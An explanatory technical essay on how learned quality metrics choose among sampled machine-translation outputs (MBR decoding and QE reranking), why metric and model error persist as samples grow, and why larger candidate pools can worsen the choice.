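# Errors in learned metrics used to choose a model's output, and why more samples do not remove them

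## How a metric comes to choose the translation

Given a source sentence, a neural machine translation system assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the target language. A further procedure, called decoding, uses these probabilities to produce the one translation a user reads. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at each step. Beam search, for years the standard choice, extends several partial translations in parallel and returns the most probable complete one it finds. A newer family of methods draws many candidate translations at random from the model, then uses an automatic quality metric, usually another neural network, to choose which to keep.

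A metric is used in place of a human judge because nobody can read several hundred drafts of every sentence. Its scores are sometimes wrong, and picking the candidate with the highest score tends to select translations that the metric overrates. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, report that nearly all the top systems in recent contests at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, used metrics to choose among candidates, either when translating or when preparing training data. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that do this.

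### Why the most probable translation is often a poor one

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding returns the model's single most probable output. Greedy decoding and beam search approximate it with less computation, and in translation they work better than exact MAP decoding. A wider beam finds more probable outputs, but past a certain width quality falls, and Stahlberg and Byrne showed in 2019 that the most probable output is often the empty string.

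Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute this to how thinly the models spread their probability. They drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. The distinct translations among those 1,000 together covered less than a tenth of the total probability for German and English news text, and less than a hundredth for the other two languages. For 47% of the sentences translated from English into German, all 1,000 samples were different. When a sentence has thousands of acceptable translations, each has a very small probability, so an output with only one possible form, such as an empty line, can rank first even if its own probability is also very small. The empty string was still rare, appearing about once in 1,000 samples when it appeared at all. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024)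 reaches the same conclusion about the most probable output, but starts from what causes bad outputs to rank first.

Taking one random sample does not improve on beam search. Eikema and Aziz scored outputs with METEOR, which matches the words of a translation to those of a human reference. On English–German news, beam search scored 34.9, while a single sample averaged 20.5. But the best of 30 samples, chosen using the reference, scored 35.7. So a small set of samples contained better translations than beam search had found, and the model could have matched beam search, as they put it, "if we knew how to choose the best sample from the set".

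### MBR decoding

With a human reference translation, one could score every candidate against it and keep the best. A sentence that still needs translating has no reference, so minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the model's own samples instead. Speech recognition and older translation systems used this method long before neural systems did. Its usual form has four steps.

1. Draw *n* translations from the model at random.
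2. Treat each one as a candidate and also as a pseudo-reference, a sampled output that does the job of a human reference.
3. Score every candidate against every pseudo-reference with the metric.
4. Average the scores of each candidate and return the candidate with the highest average.

Written as a formula, with *C* for the set of candidates, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ for the pseudo-references and *m*(*y*, *r*) for the metric's score of candidate *y* against reference *r*, the output is

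$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} m(y, r_j).$$

The "risk" in the name is the expected loss of quality, so the candidate with the highest expected score also has the lowest risk.

A model translating the German sentence *Der Zug hat Verspätung* might produce three samples: A, "The train is delayed"; B, "The train is running late"; and C, "The train has been cancelled", which is wrong. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

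| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The train is delayed | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| B: The train is running late | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| C: The train has been cancelled | 0.44 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

A wins. It scores well against B, while C scores well only against itself. The score of A against B differs slightly from the score of B against A, which is realistic. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) points out that common metrics, including COMET, give different results when the candidate and reference are swapped.

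The rule thus rewards candidates that resemble many of the other samples. An empty string does no harm because it resembles none of the other 999 samples and so scores badly. With only 30 samples and METEOR as the metric, Eikema and Aziz got 34.9 for English into Nepali, against 31.3 for beam search. For English into German news text, MBR decoding reached 31.5, which was well above the average sample but below beam search. In 2020 the method was promising but not clearly better than beam search, and METEOR was a weak metric.

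### QE reranking

The other common approach does without pseudo-references. A quality estimation (QE) metric reads the source sentence *x* and a candidate *y* and outputs a score *q*(*y*, *x*), with no reference of any sort. QE reranking applies it to each candidate and keeps the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; q(y, x).$$

In research on language models more generally, drawing *N* outputs and keeping the one a scorer rates highest is called best-of-*N*. QE reranking is best-of-*N* with a QE metric as the scorer.

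Suppose a QE metric gives the three train sentences, A, B and C, scores of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.52. The system returns B, and it would do so even if the pool contained fifty copies of C or none, because the metric scores each candidate separately. MBR decoding scores each candidate by comparing it with the others, which provides a check on strange outputs. QE reranking has no such check, so if the metric gives a strange output the highest score, the system returns it.

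The main attraction of QE reranking is that it takes less computation than MBR decoding. Chen and colleagues drew up to 512 candidates per sentence. For a pool of 512, QE reranking takes 512 runs of the metric, while full MBR decoding takes 512 × 512, or 262,144. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), an early systematic comparison of the two, also tried them in sequence, using QE metrics to cut the pool to a list short enough for MBR decoding to be practical.

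### Learned metrics and the ratings behind them

The quality of the metric limits both methods. The long-standing default was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. Such overlap scores are quick to compute, but they often underrate a correct paraphrase ("running late" has no word in common with "delayed"), and they ignore the source sentence. Some of these errors average out over a whole test set. But a decoder has to choose between single sentences, and *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* notes that overlap scores correlate poorly with human judgement at that level.

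A learned metric is a neural network trained on human ratings to score translations. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) described what became the most familiar design. A pretrained multilingual language model turns the source, the translation and the reference each into a vector. The network multiplies and subtracts these vectors to capture how the translation differs from the other two, and a final component converts the result into one number. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and a person's rating. BLEURT and MetricX, two metrics from Google, also learn by regression on human ratings. The QE version of COMET omits the reference from the input (*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, 2024). *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) presents MetricX-25, a single model of 12 billion parameters that works with or without a reference.

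Rei and colleagues tested their metric on pairs of translations that raters had scored more than 25 points apart on a 100-point scale. For English into German, BLEU agreed with the raters' order on about 62% of the pairs, and the best of three COMET models agreed on about 71%. That gain is why learned metrics took over, but the better metric still got more than a quarter of these easy pairs wrong. Finer distinctions are harder still. Juraska and colleagues found that MetricX-25 agreed with human ratings on which of two translations was better, or that they were tied, 55% of the time for English into German and 69% for English into Spanish.

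Trained metrics' advantage over simpler scores is less secure than it looked a few years ago. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three top-ranked groups on single segments included chrF, which counts shared character sequences, and two measures of vector similarity that use no human ratings. These three metrics outranked trained metrics that had recently performed well. The organisers call the result surprising and do not have a full explanation. That year's texts were longer and deliberately difficult, and covered more unusual languages, so they may have differed too much from the trained metrics' training data.

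What a learned metric learns depends on who did the rating. The most abundant data are direct assessments, in which a rater, usually not a professional, scores a whole segment from 0 to 100. The more careful procedure is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set out the version that WMT adopted. Professional translators, with the whole document in view, highlight each error and label it with a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and so on) and a severity. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to annotate gets 25. The segment's score is the total, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. Candidate C's "cancelled" for "delayed" would be a major error, giving it a score of 5.

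Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-rate the Chinese–English entries from WMT 2020 using MQM. One human translation, which crowd workers had ranked last of nine entries, came second of ten, behind only the other human translation. A metric trained on crowd ratings also learns their mistakes, so MetricX-25 is trained first on direct assessments and then on a mixture that includes MQM scores. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM as one of two de facto standards at WMT. In the other, Error Span Annotation, raters highlight errors without categorizing them and give an overall score from 0 to 100. It costs less to run than MQM, and WMT used it for 14 of 16 language pairs in 2025.

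Metrics also learn mostly from ratings of finished translations that research groups and companies entered in a contest, whereas a decoder applies them to raw random samples, some of them very odd. Juraska and colleagues add artificial examples of bad translations to the training data, such as fluent text unrelated to the source, because the contest data contain too few of them. Many decoders also use older metrics. Chen and colleagues, writing in September 2026, reranked with COMET models from 2022 because a metric the size of MetricX required too much compute to run on pools as large as theirs.

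### Regret and its three sources

The quality that people would assign to an output is its true utility. The decoder cannot observe that, and maximises the metric's score in its place, the proxy utility. Regret measures the damage: it is the true utility of the best output minus the true utility of the chosen one. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, write it as

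$$\text{regret} = u_h(y^*) - u_h(\hat{y}),$$

where *u*ₕ(*y*) is the average quality of *y* when people's own translations serve as the references, *y*\* is the output for which that average is highest, and *ŷ* is the output that the decoder returns.

In the train example, suppose the scores in the table are exactly those that people would give, and that human translators would write A half the time, B half the time and C never. The true utilities are then 0.93 for A, 0.92 for B and 0.43 for C. Choosing B gives a regret of only 0.01, but choosing C gives a regret of 0.50. A decoder can end up choosing C in three ways.

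One error is sampling error, which comes from averaging over finitely many samples. If a model produces A and B with probability 40% each and C with probability 20%, about one in ten sets of three samples contains C at least twice. C then wins because its copies agree with each other. With a thousand samples, C almost never wins. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a sentence with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.1 each appear twice among five samples, so MBR decoding weights them equally. The paper instead weights each distinct sample by the probability the model assigns to it. In its tests, ordinary sampling needed roughly twice as many samples to approximate the model's distribution equally well.

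Model error arises because the model's outputs follow a different distribution from human translations. If the model has learnt to produce C 60% of the time, C becomes the consensus. With more samples, its average score approaches 0.77, against 0.65 for A, so the choice of C only becomes more certain.

Metric error, where the metric scores translations differently from people, can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the model is the better one, with C at 20%, but the metric wrongly gives C 0.95 against A and 0.93 against B, while getting every other score right. The average for C now tends to 0.95 and the average for A to 0.84, so extra samples again make the wrong answer more certain.

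More samples can reduce sampling error, but they don't change metric error or the error from a skewed consensus. They also make the pool more likely to contain a good translation, which helps only if the metric scores it above the others. QE reranking scores each candidate without averaging or pseudo-references, so metric error is the only one of the three that affects the score. For MBR decoding, Ichihara and colleagues used this division of errors to derive a bound on regret, in which the part due to sampling shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of *n*.

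## What remains when the number of samples grows without limit

### A bound with three terms

Suppose a decoder has a fixed list of candidates and can draw as many pseudo-references as it likes. Real systems usually enlarge both together, and new candidates can improve the choice or spoil it, but a fixed list isolates the effect of averaging. Three errors separate the true utility of a candidate *y* from its observed score, the metric's average against *n* pseudo-references:

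- Sampling error, at most *a*, is the gap between the metric's average over *n* pseudo-references and its average over everything the model could produce.
- Model error, at most *b*, is the gap between people's average score against the model's outputs and their average against human translations.
- Metric error, at most *c*, is the gap between the metric's average and people's average when both score the candidate against the model's outputs.

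If these limits hold for every candidate, no observed score *s*(*y*) differs from the true utility *u*ₕ(*y*) by more than ε = *a* + *b* + *c*. Let *y*\* be the best candidate on the list and *ŷ* the one with the highest score. Then

$$u_h(y^*) \;\le\; s(y^*) + \varepsilon \;\le\; s(\hat{y}) + \varepsilon \;\le\; u_h(\hat{y}) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The middle step holds because the decoder picked the output with the highest score, and the other two use the bound on the errors. Regret is therefore at most 2(*a* + *b* + *c*).

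The factor of 2 arises because errors can lower the best candidate's score and also raise another's. Two candidates are enough for a loss of twice the largest error. If their true utilities are 0.80 and 0.70 and scores can be off by up to 0.05, both can score 0.75, and a decoder that picks the worse one loses 0.10 in utility.

Only *a* depends on *n*. For *K* candidates and scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean, gives

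$$a \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 512 candidates and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.22 with 100 pseudo-references and 0.022 with 10,000. Sampling without end only recovers the model's own distribution, as *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) points out, so the bound falls towards 2(*b* + *c*) and stops there. For QE reranking, where metric error is the only one of the three, it is 2*c* from the start.

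### An example in which averaging makes things worse

In a new example, candidates A and B have true utilities of 0.80 and 0.74, so choosing B loses 0.06 in utility. The model matches human translators perfectly, so there is no model error, but the metric's average scores over the model's outputs are 0.76 for A, which is 0.04 too low, and 0.79 for B, which is 0.05 too high.

Scores against a single pseudo-reference vary a good deal. Let the difference between them, B's score minus A's, have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging over *n* independent pseudo-references leaves the mean at 0.03 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.3/√*n*. If the average difference follows a normal distribution, the chance of choosing B is

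$$P(\text{B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.03\sqrt{n}}{0.3}\right) = \Phi(0.1\sqrt{n}),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Expected regret is 0.06 times that chance. The last column of the table gives the expected regret for an accurate metric, with average scores of 0.80 and 0.74 and the same variation.

| Pseudo-references | Chance of choosing B | Expected regret | Expected regret, accurate metric |
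|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 62% | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 84% | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.060 | 0.000 |

Choosing between A and B at random would lose 0.03 on average. With one pseudo-reference, choosing by the faulty metric loses about as much, and each additional sample increases the loss because averaging removes the noise that had hidden the metric's bias toward B.

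How fast this happens depends on the metric's margin between the two candidates. Here the standard deviation is ten times the margin, so the chance of choosing B reaches 84% at *n* = 10² = 100. If the metric scored B only 0.003 higher, reaching 84% would take 10,000 pseudo-references. With a few hundred samples, noise will often still partly mask a small margin in favor of the wrong candidate, but a large one will decide the output.

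The general bound allows a regret of up to 0.10 in this case, twice the larger of the two errors. The actual limit is 0.06, which is the 0.04 by which the metric underrates A, plus the 0.05 by which it overrates B, minus the 0.03 by which B outscores A on the metric.

### The sampling term in the regret bound

Ichihara and colleagues build their theorem on the same skeleton. They first suppose that the decoder has the correct utility function *u*, so that only sampling error and model error remain. Write *u*ₘ(*y*) for the average utility of *y* against everything the model could produce, and *û*ₘ(*y*) for its average against *n* samples. Then

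$$\begin{aligned}\text{regret} \le{} & [u_h(y^*) - u_m(y^*)] + [u_m(y^*) - \hat{u}_m(y^*)] \\ & + [\hat{u}_m(\hat{y}) - u_m(\hat{y})] + [u_m(\hat{y}) - u_h(\hat{y})].\end{aligned}$$

Adding *û*ₘ(*y*\*) − *û*ₘ(*ŷ*) to the right-hand side would make the two sides equal. The proof drops that difference because it cannot be positive if the decoder chose *ŷ* over *y*\*. The brackets containing *û*ₘ are sampling errors and the others are model errors, with one of each type for the best output and one of each for the chosen output.

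To control the sampling error for every possible output at once, the authors assume that the utility is an inner product. Each text *y* has an embedding α(*y*), a list of *d* numbers that represents it, and the utility of *y* against *y*′ is

$$u(y, y') = \alpha(y)^\top \alpha(y').$$

The inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A candidate's average score is the inner product of its embedding with the average embedding of the pseudo-references, so sampling affects the scores only through that average. Because utilities are at most 1, no embedding is longer than 1. The error in any score is therefore at most the distance between the sampled average vector and the model's true average. That distance is at most 1/√*n* on average, however many sentences the language allows.

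The paper reaches the same rate by a more general route. With probability at least 1 − δ, its sampling terms come to at most

$$\frac{3\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{36\sqrt{d\log d}}{n}.$$

The part containing *d* looks too optimistic, because the general result that the proof uses for linear functions gives a bound that shrinks as 1/√*n*, not 1/*n*. The rate still holds, since the shorter argument about the average vector doesn't involve *d*.

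The sampling term shrinks only as one over √*n*, so halving it takes four times as many samples. *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (2024) notes that the number of metric scores grows with the square of the number of samples, so the same halving takes sixteen times as many scores.

### The distance between the model and human translators

For model error the theorem uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one probability distribution into another. Picture each distribution as piles of earth, one pile per sentence, with heights equal to the probabilities. Moving earth from one sentence to another has a cost, which must be at least as large as the change in any candidate's score when one sentence replaces the other as the reference. The distance is the total cost of the cheapest way to rearrange the piles.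 With *W* for the distance between the human and the model distribution, the full bound is

$$\text{regret} \le 2W + \frac{3\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{36\sqrt{d\log d}}{n}.$$

In the train example, the better model writes "The train has been cancelled" 20% of the time, and people never do. Matching the human distribution requires moving a probability of 0.1 from that sentence to each of the two correct ones. With the scores given earlier, replacing "cancelled" with "delayed" as the reference changes a candidate's score by at most 0.56, and replacing it with "running late" changes the score by at most 0.60. The distance *W* is therefore 0.1 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.116, and the model-error term 2*W* is 0.23. The actual regret in the limit is zero, because "The train is delayed" still has the highest average score. For the worse model, which writes the wrong sentence 60% of the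 time, the term is 0.70 and the actual regret is 0.50.

No one can compute this distance for a real system, since it would require listing all possible sentences. The authors therefore also consider a model that reproduces |*D*| human translations in proportion to how often each occurs. The model-error term then shrinks as 1/√|*D*|. They offer this as an informal worst case because they expect real neural models to do better. I'm wary of reading |*D*| as the size of a training corpus.

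The analysis concerns a single source sentence, so *D* would have to consist of human translations of that sentence, and ordinary training data contain at most one.

A more practical test is whether real human translations resemble a model's samples. In *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024) ran this test on 1,000 news sentences in each of four directions, to and from English with German and Russian. They kept the method of drawing 100 candidates fixed and changed only how the model produced the 100 pseudo-references. They compared ancestral sampling, which draws from the model's unmodified probabilities; nucleus sampling, which keeps, at each step, only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability; epsilon sampling, which drops every token below a set probability; and the 100 outputs of a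 wide beam search.

Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 gave the best pseudo-references in all four translation directions, beating beam search, the worst method, by 0.4 to 0.8 COMET points. Epsilon sampling, however, gave the best candidates. Pseudo-references need to represent the range of translations people would write, whereas a good set of candidates needs only one excellent translation.

To measure that, Ohashi and colleagues described each text by its COMET scores against all the candidates, then applied anomaly detection methods. If the pseudo-references follow the human distribution, a human reference should not stand out among them. One of these methods, the local outlier factor, compares the density of points around the reference with the density around its nearest neighbours, and is about 1 for a typical member of the group. For German into English, with 50 neighbours, it was 1.47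 among the beam-search outputs and 1.01 among the nucleus samples. Yet the beam-search outputs had the higher average COMET score against the human reference, 83.0 to 78.0. They were all close to the reference but even closer to one another, so the reference lay outside their cluster.

Across six sampling set-ups, the rank correlation between this outlier measure and translation quality ranged from 0.83 to 1.00, depending on the translation direction. An earlier explanation for why some samplers work better, the total probability that the samples covered, had correlations no stronger than 0.35, with the opposite sign to the one expected. This supports the idea that closeness to the human distribution matters, but six points are very few: a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual 5% test, and two of the set-ups were the same sampler with different random seeds. The experiment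 also used COMET to choose the translations, score them and supply the descriptions for the anomaly test, so it can reveal model error only as COMET measures it.

Ichihara and colleagues extend the theorem to decoders that sample at a different temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. Their extension adds a penalty for the distance between the altered distribution and the original, even though altering the distribution can bring it closer to human translations. Applying the main theorem directly to the altered distribution gives a bound that depends only on that distribution's distance from the human one. This bound fits better with Ohashi and colleagues' finding that nucleus samples beat unaltered ones.

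### The term that metric error leaves behind

The theorem assumes a perfect metric. For a model that reproduces |*D*| human translations, a corollary replaces the correct utility *u* with a proxy *u*′, whose embeddings α′ differ from the correct ones. The proof in the preprint's appendix goes as follows.

1. Compare the correct and the proxy score of one candidate. With *v*(*y*′) as the embedding of the pseudo-reference, the difference is (α(*y*) − α′(*y*))ᵀ*v*(*y*′).
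2. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and *v*(*y*′) has a length of at most 1. The difference is therefore at most ‖α(*y*) − α′(*y*)‖, the distance between the candidate's correct and proxy embeddings.
3. Split regret into model error at the best output, model error at the chosen output, and the gap between the two outputs' average utilities under the model's distribution. The model errors together add at most 4√(log(1/δ)/|*D*|).
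4. Rewrite the remaining gap in terms of proxy scores. The chosen output has the highest proxy score, so the difference in proxy scores cannot add to the regret, and only the errors in scoring the two outputs are left.
5. Split each of those errors into a sampling part and a metric part. The sampling parts add at most 4√(log(1/δ)/*n*), and step 2 limits the metric parts.

The result is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{regret} \le{} & 4\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\,\Bigl(\frac{1}{\sqrt{|D|}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Bigr) \\ & + \|\alpha(y^*) - \alpha'(y^*)\| + \|\alpha(\hat{y}) - \alpha'(\hat{y})\|.\end{aligned}$$

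As *n* and |*D*| grow, all the terms vanish except the last two, which are the metric's error on the best output and its error on the chosen one. Together, these two errors are the embedding version of 2*c*.

The corollary in the preprint's main text is different, and worse. In place of those two distances it has 2*d*α_err, where

$$\alpha_{\text{err}} = \max_{y, y'} \|\alpha(y) - \alpha'(y')\|.$$

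Here *y* and *y*′ can be different texts, so α_err is positive even for a perfect metric. If α′ equals α, α_err is the distance between the two least similar samples. If those samples have embeddings of length 1 and a similarity of 0.9, the distance is about 0.45. With 1,024-dimensional embeddings, the term then exceeds 900, while the largest possible regret is 1. Nothing in the appendix explains the factor *d*. The appendix bound is the one to use.

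That bound also needs two corrections. Step 1 accounts for embedding error in the candidate but not in the pseudo-reference. A metric that uses the same faulty embeddings for both can make up to twice the error, so the error that remains as the number of samples grows can reach four times the largest embedding error instead of twice. Step 5 treats the chosen output as fixed before sampling, although the decoder uses the samples to choose it. The proof of the main theorem handles this dependence with an extra term in *d*, which the corollary omits. With both corrections, the metric term still does not depend on *n*.

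### Where the theorem applies

The inner-product assumption does not cover the metrics that translation systems use most, such as COMET and MetricX, as the authors acknowledge. An inner product treats the candidate and reference alike and ignores the source sentence, whereas COMET treats them differently and uses the source. Similarity between sentence embeddings fits the assumption. The authors also list BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts through their embeddings, but it matches each word to its closest counterpart and so is not strictly a single inner product.

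For sampling error, the exclusion matters less than it seems. Suppose that *n* samples serve as both candidates and pseudo-references. Each candidate meets *n* − 1 samples drawn independently of it, plus itself. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for any metric with scores between 0 and 1,

$$a \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

for all candidates at once. With 512 samples and 95% confidence, *a* is about 0.10. The logarithm makes the decrease slightly slower than one over √*n*, but the argument needs no embeddings and covers a COMET model whose scores stay in that range. The limits on *b* and *c* never depended on the form of the metric.

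A more serious gap is that the theorem defines *y*\* as the best of all possible outputs, while the decoder chooses only from its *n* samples. The step that drops *û*ₘ(*y*\*) − *û*ₘ(*ŷ*) is valid if *y*\* is among those samples. Otherwise *y*\* might score higher than all of them, which would make the difference positive.

The bound fails in a small example. Suppose four translations, each with a probability of almost one quarter, have nothing in common, so each scores 1 against itself and 0 against the others. A fifth, with a probability of one in a billion, scores 0.5 against each of the four. Inner products of four-dimensional embeddings can produce exactly these scores. If the model matches the human distribution, the common translations have a true utility of 0.25 and the rare one 0.50. A decoder with 10,000 samples will almost certainly not draw the rare one, so its regret is 0.25,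 which exceeds the theorem's bound of about 0.06 at 95% confidence.

The paper assumes that the candidates and the reference outputs are the same set. If that set contained every possible output, the step would be valid, but no decoder could search it. It is simpler to measure regret against the best candidate in the pool, as in the argument with *a*, *b* and *c*, and to count the loss from better outputs missing from the pool separately.

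The paper's simulations do not show how large the metric term is in practice, because the decoder always has the correct utility and there is no metric error. They use 10,000 artificial outputs, up to 500 samples and embeddings with *d* = 4. The authors call the bound tight in one of these simulations, but they also list the lack of a proof of tightness among the paper's limitations. With 500 samples, |*D*| = 5,000 and 90% confidence, the formula gives a bound of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the runs that vary *n*, the value of *d* in the formula is hard to justify, because the utilities come from a general symmetric table of scores, which need not have a four-dimensional embedding.

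### What "irreducible" means

Metric error is irreducible only in the sense that drawing more samples does not reduce it. Ichihara and colleagues write that their upper bound on the loss does not converge to zero because the metric term remains. An upper bound limits how large the loss can be, but does not show that there is any. In the train example with the better model, the model-error term stays at 0.23 however many samples are drawn, yet the decoder makes the right choice. Proving that some loss must occur requires a lower bound, which Ichihara and colleagues note they do not have.

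The same caution applies to their finding that, with enough samples, the upper bound for MBR decoding drops below the one for MAP decoding. A method with a smaller upper bound can still have the larger loss. The two bounds also limit different kinds of regret, a difference in utility for MBR decoding and a difference in probability for MAP decoding. With 1,024-dimensional embeddings, 95% confidence and unlimited training data, the formula shows the MBR bound dropping below the MAP bound only at about 190,000 samples.

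A metric error causes regret only if it changes the choice. A candidate B beats a better candidate A in the limit only if the errors favour B over A by more than A's true advantage. A metric that scores every translation 0.2 too low has *c* = 0.2, which gives a bound of 0.4, but it ranks the candidates perfectly and so causes no regret. If the best candidate leads every other by more than 2(*b* + *c*), it wins once *n* is large enough, whatever form the errors take.

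For QE reranking, any distortion that keeps the scores in the same order is harmless. MBR decoding averages scores before it ranks candidates, so its metric must also get the sizes of the differences roughly right. Suppose people would score one candidate 0.6 against each of two references, and another candidate 0.9 against the first and 0.2 against the second. The averages are 0.60 and 0.55. A metric that returned the square of each human score would keep all the individual scores in the right order, but the averages would become 0.36 and 0.425, and MBR would choose the worse candidate.

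A better metric does reduce the term, and better human ratings to train it on can too. In the example with true utilities of 0.80 and 0.74, the metric's errors favour B by 0.09 in total. Cutting both errors by a tenth would leave B ahead, and the regret in the limit would still be 0.06. Cutting them by more than a third would put A ahead, and the regret would fall to zero. For any one pair of candidates, then, a better metric reduces the regret only if it changes which candidate is chosen. Across a test set, the true gaps between candidates vary from sentence to sentence, so the same improvement would correct some choices but not others, and the average regret would fall gradually.

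## Why a larger pool of candidates can make the choice worse

### Two effects of drawing more samples

The limit of 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) on regret holds for a fixed list of candidates. A longer list offers more good translations to choose from, but it also gives the metric more chances to overrate a poor one.

A larger sample has no other effect in QE reranking, but in MBR decoding, where the samples usually serve as pseudo-references too, it also makes every score steadier.

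A larger pool reduces the effect of random noise but increases the largest error that averaging cannot remove. Suppose each comparison with a pseudo-reference has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the metric also has a fixed error for each candidate, which is the same for every pseudo-reference and varies across candidates with a standard deviation of 1. Assume both errors are normally distributed and independent across candidates. Averaging over *N* pseudo-references cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√*N*, so the largest boost from noise among *N* candidates averages 0.49 when *N* is 10, 0.25 when *N* is 100 and 0.10 when *N* is 1,000. The largest boost from fixed error averages 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 for the same pool sizes. In practice the noise matters even less, because all the candidates are compared with the same pseudo-references and so share part of it.

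### When more candidates always help

A growing maximum error need not make the output worse, because good translations also reach higher scores in a larger pool. Take QE reranking, and measure the metric's score *M* and the true quality *T* in standard deviations from their averages over the model's outputs. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

$$T = \rho M + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E,$$

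where *E* is a standard normal variable independent of *M*. Choosing the highest score among *N* candidates raises *M* to the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. It leaves *E* at zero on average, because the metric has no information about *E*. The expected true quality of the chosen candidate is therefore ρ times that maximum. With a correlation of 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Candidates | Best in the pool | Chosen by the metric | Gap |
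|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

As the pool grows, the chosen translation keeps improving, but the best one in the pool improves more than three times as fast, so the gap between them widens from 1.08 to 2.27 standard deviations. Selecting with this metric would require about four million candidates to match the quality of selecting from ten with a perfect metric.

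A correlation of 0.3 is low but realistic for reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score a language model's responses to general requests. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues compared three reward models with a more accurate one and found average rank correlations of 0.32, 0.39 and 0.40 (*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, 2025).

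In the normal example, regret can occur even when the metric does not overestimate quality on average. A metric calibrated by regression on human ratings would predict a quality of 0.3*M* for a candidate with score *M*. That prediction is right on average for the chosen candidate, however large the pool. The regret arises because the best candidate usually does not get the highest score.

This slow growth matches an early finding about reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied best-of-*N* and reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) summarises their result: selection by the true reward improves quality in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen outputs has moved from the model's own. For best-of-*N* this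 divergence is at most log *N* − 1 + 1/*N*, which gives 1.40, 3.62 and 5.91 for the three pool sizes in the table. The expected maxima are each about 1.3 times the square roots of these figures. Gao and colleagues also found that true quality fell when selection by a learned scorer went too far, which cannot happen in the normal example.

A larger pool raises the winning score. Whether that improves the choice depends on how candidates' average true quality changes with their score. If average quality keeps rising with the score, as it does in the normal example, more candidates always help. But if it starts to fall at the highest scores, a large enough pool will raise the winning score into that range.

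### One rare output that the metric overrates

One proof in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with only three possible outputs. The example here has the same structure but different numbers.

| Output | Probability | True utility | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and useless | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rare and useless | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

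Best-of-*N* returns the good output if the pool contains it but not the rare one. This happens with probability 0.999ᴺ − 0.899ᴺ, which is also the expected true utility.

| Candidates | Expected true utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 44 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 |

This metric has a correlation of 0.99 with true utility over the model's ordinary outputs, yet using it to choose from a large pool produces a very poor output. In the normal example, choosing with a metric whose correlation was only 0.3 kept improving the output as the pool grew. Correlation mostly reflects common outputs, so it cannot show how accurate a metric is on the one output in a thousand that gets the top score.

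With reward models, quality can start to fall even in small pools. Jinnai and colleagues cite an experiment in which best-of-*N* got worse beyond 16 candidates. A quarter of the preference labels in that experiment were wrong, which is about how often real annotators disagree. In their own test of a reward model trained on little data, the decline began beyond 32 candidates.

### What a small average error allows

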